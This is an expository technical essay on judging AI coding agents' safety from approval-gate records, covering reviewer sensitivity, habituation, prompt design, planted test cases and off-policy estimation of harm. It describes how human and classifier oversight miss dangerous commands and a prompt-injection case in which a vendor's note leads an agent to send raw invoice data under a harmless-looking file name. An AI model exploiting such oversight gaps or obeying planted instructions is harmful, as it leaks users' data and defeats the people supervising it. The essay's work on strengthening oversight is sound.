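How often greedy learners get stuck depends on the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews the theory and reports that they typically have some chance of permanent failure when choosing among several unrelated options. But Jiang and colleagues mention a spam-filtering study by Sculley in which a plain greedy strategy did better than the random exploration proposed for apple tasting. Exploration always has a downside, and it is worthwhile only if the greedy rule would otherwise have stayed wrong.

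The same problem occurs in current language-model software. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes speeding up text generation by drafting several tokens (words or pieces of words) ahead and then checking them. A greedy controller that underestimates how many drafted tokens will pass the check makes only short drafts, so it may never get the data that would correct the estimate. The remedy is to make full-length drafts at random, with a small known probability.

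### What exploration costs

Theorists measure a learner's performance by its *regret*, how much more it loses over $T$ decisions than the best fixed rule would have. A learner that stays wrong has regret proportional to $T$. In apple tasting, a learner that explores can typically keep its regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

The original method takes an ordinary learning algorithm and turns some of its rejections into acceptances at random, less and less often as time goes on. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, give its guarantee. Suppose that the ordinary algorithm, if it saw the right answer every time, would make at most $M_+$ wrong acceptances and $M_-$ wrong rejections. Without that information, the expected number of mistakes is at most

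$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

Region B produces 180,000 actions a year. If $M_+$ is 20 and $M_-$ is 5, the limit is about 1,900 mistakes, counting both unnecessary reviews and harmful actions that run. Four times as many actions would only double the limit, to about 3,800.

This guarantee holds when some rule available to the learner is always right. Raman and colleagues show that in this setting the lowest achievable number of mistakes can stay constant, grow like $\sqrt{T}$ or grow like $T$, depending on how rich the set of possible rules is. They also prove that when labels are noisy and the set of rules is not too rich, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that can choose the order of the cases, as an auditor can with a log of past actions. With this choice, the number of mistakes sometimes grows only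 logarithmically, but with noisy labels regret still grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

These results compare the learner with one fixed rule, which is a poor standard for an agent that changes. Reducing exploration over time makes sense if the right answer stays the same, but a company that did this would be checking very little if the agent were updated in the third year.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the closest match to an approval gate. Its learner can classify a case itself or abstain and pass the case to a more reliable system, and it receives the right answer only when it abstains. For an agent, abstaining means asking a person. The method keeps a list of the candidate rules with no observed mistakes. When the rules on the list allow the learner to act, it usually does, but with probability $p$ it abstains anyway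 and removes any rule that would have been wrong. The list always includes the rule "always abstain", which cannot make a mistake, so the random abstentions never stop.

Over $T$ cases this adds about $pT$ questions, and a bad rule makes on the order of $1/p$ mistakes before the learner catches it. In region B, a review probability of 1% would mean 150 reviews a month. On average, the company would find its first harmful action after about 100 had been proposed, which would take 20 days at the rate after the update. A probability of 0.1% would require only 15 reviews a month, but the average wait would be more than six months. Gangrade and colleagues prove that any learner that limits its mistakes to about $T^{\mu}$ must accept about $T^{1-\mu}$ extra questions, for any $\mu$ between 0 and 1.

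Their learner drops a rule after a single mistake because only a rule that makes no mistakes meets the standard. The company's problem is harder because it accepted some harm when it automated B. It now has to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and one harmful action in the sample is not enough evidence to do that.

### Fixed rules and random ones

Most approval gates use fixed rules, so the same command in the same settings always gets the same treatment. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies lending and other decisions with selective labels, and shows why fixed rules are bad at correcting themselves.

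Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank starts by lending to everybody above some credit score, fits a model to the repayments, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. They tried starting cutoffs from 500 to 800, with 10,000 applicants for each. Cutoffs of 650 or more led to practically useless lending rules, however much data the bank collected. Lower cutoffs sometimes led to nearly optimal rules, but with any fixed cutoff, the bank learns nothing about the applicants below it.

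They also prove that a bank that starts out too strict cannot reach the best lending rule, however many times it updates, if its updates never extend loans to people it would previously have refused. This can easily happen with learning algorithms that change only in response to errors. A model that predicts repayment correctly for everyone who gets a loan has no errors to learn from, even if it is wrong about everyone else.

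An approval gate gets human verdicts only on the actions it sends to a person. If it is too lenient, it gets no verdicts on the actions it should have sent, so it stays too lenient. Banks have the opposite problem of staying too strict, because they get repayment data only from the loans they approve.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an *exploring* policy, which meets the positivity condition from the previous section. Each case needs only a small chance of producing a label. Cases can be chosen at random, but taking every $n$-th case would also work. One of their policies lends to everyone who looks creditworthy and randomly to some of the others, with a lower probability the less creditworthy they look. The equivalent for an agent would be to review every action that looks risky and a random share of those that look safe.

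A test of this used data about defendants in Florida, including whether the police rearrested them within two years. The fixed rules did slightly better at first. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies were ahead even on total benefit since the start, which takes into account the benefit lost while exploring. The test treated the data set as complete, although earlier decisions had probably shaped it too. The population also did not change over time.

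Exploring should be easier to justify with AI agents than in banking or the courts. A bank explores by making loans it expects to lose money on, and a court by releasing people it considers dangerous. A company explores by having a person review an agent's action that would otherwise have run unchecked, which takes time and delays the action but does not expose anyone to more harm. If the company picks these actions at random, the choice also cannot depend on facts missing from the log, such as which database is in use.

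## How far can the human verdicts be trusted?

Sending a randomly chosen action to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Two rates measure this ability. *Reviewer sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of harmful actions that reviewers deny, and the *false-denial rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless actions that they deny.

The earlier examples assumed that reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions in region B, which was probably generous. Suppose instead that they catch 40% and wrongly deny 1% of harmless actions. They then deny 30 of the 75 harmful actions a month and about 149 of the 14,925 harmless ones, so the approval rate is 98.8%. The other 45 harmful actions run with a person's approval, and all 75 would run if the company automated B.

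Very different reviewers could produce the same approval rate:

| Reviewers in region B | Harmful actions denied | Harmless actions denied | Approval rate | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch everything | 75 | 104 | 98.8% | 0 |
| Catch 40% | 30 | 149 | 98.8% | 45 |
| Deny at random | 1 | 178 | 98.8% | 74 |

Nearly all the proposals are harmless, so the approval rate mostly reflects how reviewers treat harmless actions. It is not a safety rate.

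Poor reviewing makes the approval record weaker evidence that the agent is safe, but it also means that the company loses less by giving up review. Automating B adds 30 harmful actions a month if reviewers catch 40% of them, and only 1 if they deny at random. In either case the total after automation is 75 a month, and a company with bad reviewers still has to decide whether it can accept that many.

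### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic has directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

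The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that Anthropic uses for automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
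| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Adding a tester's approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although people who saw fewer prompts might read them more carefully.

The experiment did not measure how often the testers or the classifier stop harmless commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

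Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If fatigue explains the drop, a company can't use a single sensitivity figure for its reviewers, because their sensitivity depends on how many prompts they have already answered that day. But Anthropic does not report how many testers had seen 50 prompts, or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

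Sampling error on the 13.6% is small, about 2 percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the figure applies to other reviewers. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live system. Knowing someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to spot. The experiment is good evidence that sensitivity can be very low, but a company can't use it to predict what its own reviewers would catch. If reviewers in region B did as badly as the testers, they would stop about 10 of the 75 harmful actions a month.

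Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the result, along with attack tests and an analysis of real sessions, when it announced that the classifier would become the default. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

Developers, like hired testers, can be inattentive, by their own account. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users see more incidents and also approve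 more. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't measure how many harmful actions these developers let through. Still, the results suggest that a team with a good record in code review may be careless with approval prompts.

### Do reviewers get less careful, or do agents get better?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in reviewers over a longer period. They studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that AI agents submitted to public projects in 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests.

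Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal parts. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. These rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts, partly because a reviewer can comment on a pull request without approving or rejecting it. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

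Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers stopped looking closely after many good experiences. Another explanation is that the agents improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. The four agents with enough data all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues say they have no direct measure of code quality over time.

Most of the evidence could mean either that reviewers became more lenient towards agents or that the agents improved. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming lenient towards everybody, but better agents would produce this pattern too. The drop in comments is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Requests for changes fell by half over the same reviews, from 11.2% to 5.6%.

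A regression gives habituation somewhat more support. Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. Approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered. However, a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating their effects. Approval may also have risen because reviewers learned which tasks to give an agent.

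The study therefore doesn't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes, and an approval record doesn't show this either. Suppose the agent in region B doesn't change, but its reviewers get tired and deny half as many actions of every kind, catching 20% of harmful actions and wrongly denying 0.5% of harmless ones. Denials fall from 1.2% of proposals to 0.6%, while harmful actions that run rise from 45 a month to 60. Under a rule like Weber and Taneja's, which requires a falling correction rate, the drop in denials would count in favour of promotion.

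### What the prompt shows

Some bad verdicts are caused by the approval prompt rather than the person answering it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

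*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts lead to better verdicts. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the user has forbidden sending this data.

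The experiment had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, of which 6 were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 39 s |
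| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33 s |

For the invoice, the last version states that the attachment contains raw rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. Sensitivity rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with this version. Most of the gain came from showing more information. Organising that information around the consequence accounted for 8 percentage points, but this effect may not be real, because the adjusted 95% interval ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

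The better prompts raised false denials from 8% to 14% and roughly doubled the time each decision took. For the 15,000 actions in region B, an extra 17 seconds each would add about 70 hours of reviewing a month. The statement of consequences also has to be right. The software that produces it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A wrong or incomplete statement might lead people to approve something they would otherwise have questioned, but the experiment did not include such statements.

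Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, compared with 1 in 200 in region B. People are worse at finding rare things. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when untrained observers look for an object that appears in 10% of images or fewer, they can miss 40% or more. The volunteers were also far more suspicious than real users. If reviewers in B wrongly denied 14% of harmless actions, they would reject about 2,100 a month, whereas Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which prompts work best than about how many unsafe requests reviewers would catch in practice.

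It shows a further problem with comparing approval rates over time. Volunteers with the short description approved 73% of all requests, and those with the fullest prompt approved 55%, though the requests came from the same set. A company that improves its prompts should expect its agent's approval rate to fall.

### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

If a company knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can in principle work backwards from the denials to the harm rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Let $q$ be the share of proposals that reviewers deny and $h$ the share that are harmful. Denials are either correct or mistaken, so

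$$q = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In region B, reviewers deny 179.25 of 15,000 proposals on average, so $q$ is 1.195%. With $s$ at 40% and $f$ at 1%, the formula gives 0.195/39 = 0.5%, the true rate. If $s$ equals $f$, reviewers deny harmful and harmless actions at the same rate, so their denials provide no information about harm, and the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero.

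The difficulty is that nobody tells the company $s$ and $f$. Here is what it would conclude from the same denials with slightly different values of $f$:

| Assumed false-denial rate | Estimated harm rate | Harmful actions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.01% | 151 |
| 0.9% | 0.75% | 113 |
| 1.0% | 0.50% | 75 |
| 1.1% | 0.24% | 37 |
| 1.2% | −0.01% | −2 |

Raising the assumed false-denial rate from 1% to 1.2% makes the estimate negative. At 1.2%, reviewers would deny 180 actions a month even if none were harmful, but they denied only about 179. As Edwards and colleagues note, an impossible estimate shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does when estimating how many people have antibodies. A company that did this for region B might report that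 its agent does no harm, even though the negative estimate showed only that one of the company's assumptions was slightly off.

Mistakes about sensitivity matter too, but less. Halving $s$ to 20% roughly doubles the estimate, to 1.03%.

The company could estimate both error rates by giving reviewers cases with known answers. Suppose it uses $m$ harmful cases to estimate $s$ and $r$ harmless ones to estimate $f$, and then applies the results to $n$ ordinary proposals. The variance of the estimated harm rate is approximately

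$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{s(1-s)\,h^2}{m}+\frac{f(1-f)(1-h)^2}{r}\right]$$

With 15,000 proposals, 100 harmful test cases and 1,000 harmless ones, the standard error is 0.84 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5% harm rate the company is trying to measure. About 92% of the variance comes from the last term, the uncertainty about $f$. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, one month of verdicts would only narrow the harm rate to between 0.05% and 0.95%.

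Edwards and colleagues have the same problem in their own example. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It used a false-positive rate estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

The correction works best when the condition is common or false alarms are very rare, and neither is true in region B. The error rates must also match the reviewers whose verdicts the company is correcting and the conditions they worked in, so it would be a mistake to use the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers or a figure from the company's own reviewers on a quiet day.

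The company could avoid most of this problem in Region B, which has few enough denials to investigate all 179, for example by running the denied commands in a disposable copy of the system. If it finds that 30 would have done harm, and it knows that its reviewers catch 40% of harmful actions, it can infer that there were 30/0.4 = 75 harmful actions that month. This calculation doesn't require the false-denial rate. If the 40% came from 100 test cases, the 95% range is very roughly 40 to 110 harmful actions a month, which is wide but usable. The result depends heavily on the reviewers' sensitivity, so the test cases used to measure it have to be good.

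### Planted test cases

To measure sensitivity, a company can plant harmful proposals among the real ones and count how many its reviewers deny. The software must stop these proposals from being carried out, even if a reviewer approves them, and keep them out of the approval record. If reviewers deny 40 of 100 planted proposals, their sensitivity is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend tests of this kind in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A company can invent the cases, so that it already knows the right answers, or replay past near misses. For past cases, they suggest that people with enough time and resources first establish the right answer, which the company then compares with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

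*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing that such tests decide how autonomous an agent already is. At one level of its draft scheme for banks, a person must approve every material action. If the record shows that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as working at the next level up, whatever its settings and whether or not the company meant to promote it. The evidence would include how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch.

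For years, airports have tested screeners with planted cases, using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who miss too many may have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied one European airport, where screeners detected 88% of the planted items. The study asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images with planted items. About 34% looked wrong because the object was badly placed or the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

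If screeners can recognise a planted image as artificial, their hit rate overstates the share of real weapons they would find. The gap could be large. *Individual differences* cites miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screeners, although that figure comes from a different test, so it can't be compared directly with the 88%.

The same error would also affect the estimate for region B. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted commands because they were obvious, but only 40% of real harmful actions, the company would divide its 30 confirmed catches by 0.8 and conclude that there were about 38 harmful actions a month, half the true number. A command to wipe the disk during a session about fixing a web page is too obvious to be a good test case. Hossain's invoice file is a better one, because each step leading up to it looks reasonable. Replayed near misses are probably better still, although they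 include only the kinds of harm that somebody has already noticed.

Planting cases also changes how reviewers perform. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and adding extra trials that contained the letter made them better at finding it in the ordinary trials. The benefit seems to come from making the target feel more common. This is a good reason to plant cases, but it complicates the measurement. A hundred planted cases a month in region B would raise the number of harmful proposals that reviewers see from 75 to 175. The company would then be measuring reviewers' sensitivity at that higher frequency, and the figure might not hold once the planting stopped.

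The improvement was also narrow. When the students had to look for two letters but only one appeared in the extra trials, they improved only at finding that one. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reading shell commands, and Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether tests of this kind predict how reviewers handle unusual cases in real work. But if the result carries over, a company that plants only file deletions could make its reviewers better at spotting file deletions but not leaked passwords.

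## Can old approval records predict how the agent will behave with more autonomy?

Even perfect reviewers judge only the actions that the gate sends them. To isolate this problem, suppose for now that reviewers always judge correctly whether an action is harmful. Can a year of their verdicts predict how much harm a more permissive gate would let through?

Predicting an agent's behavior from old approval records is a problem in *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a new policy would do from data collected under an old one. A *policy* is a rule that picks a decision for each case. Websites, for example, use off-policy evaluation to judge a new way of choosing news articles without first trying it on readers. The methods work well if some of the old policy's decisions were random. Most approval gates don't make random decisions, so for many actions the old records give only a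 range of possible answers, which can be very wide.

### Three estimators

Suppose a small company's gate picks 20% of file edits and 80% of shell commands at random and sends them to careful reviewers.

| Kind of action | Proposed | Chance of review | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 2 |
| Shell commands | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 40 |

The reviewers found that 42 of the 1,000 actions they reviewed were harmful, or 4.2%. That overstates the harm rate across all 2,000 actions, because most of the reviewed actions were shell commands, which are riskier.

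*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by letting each reviewed action stand for several. An edit had a 1 in 5 chance of review, so each reviewed edit counts as 5 edits, and each reviewed command counts as 1.25 commands. If $e(x)$ is the review probability of an action with features $x$, the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat h_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_i\,Y_i}{e(X_i)} = \frac{2/0.2 + 40/0.8}{2{,}000} = \frac{60}{2{,}000} = 3.0\%$$

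*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) defines the weight more generally as the probability that the new policy would make the logged decision, divided by the probability that the old policy made it. Here the new policy is to review everything, so the numerator is 1.

The method requires that the review probabilities are known, that every action has some chance of being reviewed (positivity), and that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an action was reviewed doesn't depend on its outcome once the recorded information is accounted for. Small review probabilities make the estimate unstable. Finding one more harmful edit in review would have raised the estimated total from 60 harmful actions to 65. If the review probability for edits had been 1%, that one edit would have added 100 instead of 5.

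*Outcome modelling*, also known as the direct method, ignores the review probabilities. It fits a model $\hat m(x)$ that predicts the chance of harm from an action's features, and averages the predictions over all actions, reviewed or not:

$$\hat h_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat m(X_i)$$

A model with separate rates for edits (1%) and commands (5%) predicts 10 + 50 = 60 harmful actions, which again gives 3.0%. A cruder model that applies a single rate of 4.2% to both predicts 84. The method works only if the model's predictions are accurate for the actions that nobody reviewed.

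The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighting to correct the errors that show up among the reviewed actions:

$$\hat h_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The crude model predicts 8.4 harmful edits among the 200 reviewed, but there were 2. That error of −6.4 is multiplied by 5, for a correction of −32. The model predicts 33.6 harmful commands among the 800 reviewed, but there were 40. That error of +6.4 is multiplied by 1.25, for a correction of +8. Adding both corrections to the model's original estimate of 84 gives 60, which is the correct total. The good model would also give 60, even with the wrong review probabilities, because its errors among the reviewed actions add up to zero for each kind of action. The estimate is therefore correct if either the model or the review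 probabilities are right.

### Why a fixed gate defeats them

The gate in the running example leaves nothing to chance.

| Region | Chance of review | Chance of running without review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The company has no reviewed actions from A and no unreviewed ones from B, so positivity fails in both regions. Tamano notes that such failures are common because real systems often follow hard eligibility rules or safety constraints, and an approval gate is such a rule.

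Under the manager's proposal, all 95,000 monthly actions in A and B would run automatically. Suppose the company wants to know what share of them are harmful. Each action in B has a weight of 1, and the verdicts show 75 harmful actions. Each action in A would have a weight of 1/0, which is undefined. An analyst who leaves A's actions out of the sum but still divides by 95,000 gets 75/95,000, or 0.08%, which assumes that no action in A is harmful.

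Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* that this mistake always pushes the estimate down. In their toy example, a website always shows three items in the same order, while a new policy would use that order only 10% of the time. The data contain nothing about the other 90%, so the weighted estimate counts its value as zero. When a website measures sales, this makes the new policy look worse than it is, which at least favours caution, but when a company measures harm, it makes automation look safer than it is.

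Outcome modelling does produce a number for region A, but only by extrapolating. Suppose review shows that 0.5% of actions in B and 2% in C are harmful, and that the software gives actions in A, B and C risk scores of 1, 2 and 3. Three models fit these two rates perfectly:

- If harm quadruples with each point of risk, the rate in A is 0.125%, or 100 harmful actions a month.
- If harm rises by 1.5 percentage points with each point of risk, the rate in A is −1%, which an analyst would probably round up to zero.
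- If harm levels off below a score of 2, the rate in A is 0.5%, or 400 harmful actions a month.

The doubly robust estimator can't choose between them. Its correction uses only reviewed actions, so in region A it simply repeats the model's prediction.

Some methods use randomness from elsewhere in the system. Tanaka and colleagues use the variation in what website visitors click on. Their estimator replaces the probability that the site shows a ranking with the probability that a visitor clicks on an item, which is above zero for many items even if the site never varies the order. For an agent, the closest equivalent might be users happening to inspect an automatic edit after it has run. But people tend to look when something seems wrong, so the chance that they inspect an edit depends on harm in ways the log doesn't record.

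Tamano's own method calculates the weights from an earlier context instead of the current one. For example, knowing only which project a session belongs to doesn't settle whether the next action will need review, so the review probability given the project lies between 0 and 1. The method must also assume that, once the project and the gate's decision are fixed, the model's error does not depend on the current action. That is hard to believe for an agent, since the danger usually lies in the particular command.

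### How wide is the range?

Without positivity, the company can still work out which answers are possible. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the quantity of interest into a part that the data determine and a part that they don't. For the company, the first part is the 75 harmful actions in B. The second is the unknown number of harmful actions in A, $H_A$, which could be anything from 0 to 80,000:

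$$\frac{75}{95{,}000} \;\le\; \frac{75+H_A}{95{,}000} \;\le\; \frac{80{,}075}{95{,}000}$$

The harm rate across A and B is therefore between 0.08% and 84%. Statisticians call such limits *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. They are valid whatever region A is like, and more of the same records would not narrow them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that matter under the new policy but rarely appear in the logs.

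Nobody at the company believes that 84% of these actions are harmful, because someone would have noticed that much harm. This reasoning can give a tighter limit, but only if the company assumes it notices some minimum share of harmful actions. Suppose it has heard of 8 incidents in A. If it notices at least 2% of the harmful actions there, A contains at most about 400 of them, and the upper limit for A and B together drops to 0.5%. If it can only be sure of noticing at least 0.1%, the limit is 8.5%. These figures ignore chance variation in the 8 incidents.

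Khan and colleagues narrow the range in another way, by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Let $\mu(x)$ be the harm rate among actions with features $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ be some measure of the distance between two sets of features. The assumption is that

$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

where the number $L$ limits how quickly harm can change. Each reviewed action $x_j$ then limits the harm rate of every unreviewed action $x$:

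$$\max_j\,\bigl[\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\bigr] \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \min_j\,\bigl[\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\bigr]$$

Khan and colleagues prove that, under the assumption, no method can get a narrower range from the same data. For example, if $L=1$ and every action in A is within a distance of 0.02 of a kind of action in B with a harm rate of 0.5%, the harm rate in A is at most 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%.

Their framework also covers *monotonicity*, the assumption that harm never falls as some risk score rises. If the actions in A have lower risk scores than those in B, then A is at most as harmful as B. The table compares how these assumptions affect the upper limit. The lower limit is 0.08% in every case.

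| Assumption about region A | Highest harm rate in A and B together |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Smoothness with $L=5$ | 8.9% |
| Smoothness with $L=1$ | 2.2% |
| No more harmful than B | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same data, so all of the improvement comes from the assumptions. The last row gives the most useful answer, but that answer depends on the gate's designers having sorted the actions correctly, which is part of what the company wants to check.

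Khan and colleagues tested smoothness bounds on an hour of records from 2009, in which Yahoo had shown news articles to visitors at random. They kept only part of the data, to imitate a site that never showed less promising articles to certain visitors. Then they estimated the click rates of policies that would show those articles more widely. With $L=1$, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. Because the original data were random, they could also estimate the true click rates, and for larger values of $L$ the smoothness bounds consistently overlapped with those estimates. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rates.

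The test was easier than the company's problem, though, because only 4.3% to 16.8% of its cases lacked overlap, while 84% of the company's actions in regions A and B together lack a verdict. The ranges also shrank least where the share of cases without overlap was highest.

Choosing $L$ is also difficult. In another experiment, on yeast protein data, the method's range with $L=3$ included the true value 97% of the time in samples of 10,000. With $L=2$ it did so about 10% of the time, and with $L=1$ never, mostly because the data contradicted the assumption and the method could give no range. So data can show that $L$ is too small but not that it is large enough, since outcomes may change faster among unseen cases.

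Khan and colleagues therefore suggest working backwards from the decision. Suppose the company would accept a harm rate of up to 1% across A and B. That allows 950 harmful actions a month, of which 875 could be in A, giving A a harm rate of about 1.1%. Since A is at a distance of 0.02 from actions with a harm rate of 0.5%, staying within this limit requires $L$ to be no more than about 0.3. The company can then ask its engineers whether the harm rate could change that slowly.

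### One changed argument

Old approval records often can't predict how an agent will behave with more autonomy, because commands that look alike can have very different effects. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one order from a database, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes all of them. Many tools have a `--dry-run` option that shows what a command would do without doing it, and a command that is harmless with that option can be destructive without it.

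If two such commands are 0.02 apart, and one is always harmless while the other is always harmful, then $L$ must be at least 50. With $L=50$, a harmless reviewed command puts no limit on any command 0.02 or more away from it, and the range goes back to the Manski bounds. Khan and colleagues warn about this for categorical features, where the average outcome can differ greatly between categories. They add that with many features, most cases are far apart anyway, so the bounds are loose.

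A distance based on meaning isn't much safer than one based on spelling. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a general-purpose language encoder can place two texts close together when they differ by a single negation, even though quite different things happen next. They train their own encoder on what followed in the logs. A company could similarly compare actions by their effects, such as which files they change, whether the change can be undone and whether data leave the network. That seems much better than comparing text, but somebody still has to predict the effects of commands unlike anything in the reviewed data.

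A "don't ask again" rule relies on a cruder form of the same assumption, namely that the rest of the command line doesn't matter.

### What disagreements between reviewers can reveal

Another source of chance is which reviewer gets an action. If the company assigns reviewers at random, each gets the same mix of actions, apart from luck, so differences in their strictness work like an experiment. This approach requires reviewers to disagree, so we can no longer assume they are perfect.

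Suppose three reviewers each get a random 5,000 of the actions in region B, and the company later investigates everything they approved.

| Reviewer | Actions denied | Approved actions that did harm | Possible harm rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 5 | 0.10% to 2.10% |
| Moderate | 50 | 13 | 0.26% to 1.26% |
| Lenient | 20 | 17 | 0.34% to 0.74% |

As before, the low end of each range assumes that all the denied actions were harmless, and the high end assumes that all were harmful. Since all three reviewers got the same mix of actions, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.34% to 0.74%. Pooling the reviewers gives a wider range of 0.23% to 1.37%. Statisticians call the assignment of reviewers an *instrument* because it changes the decision but affects the outcome only through the decision.

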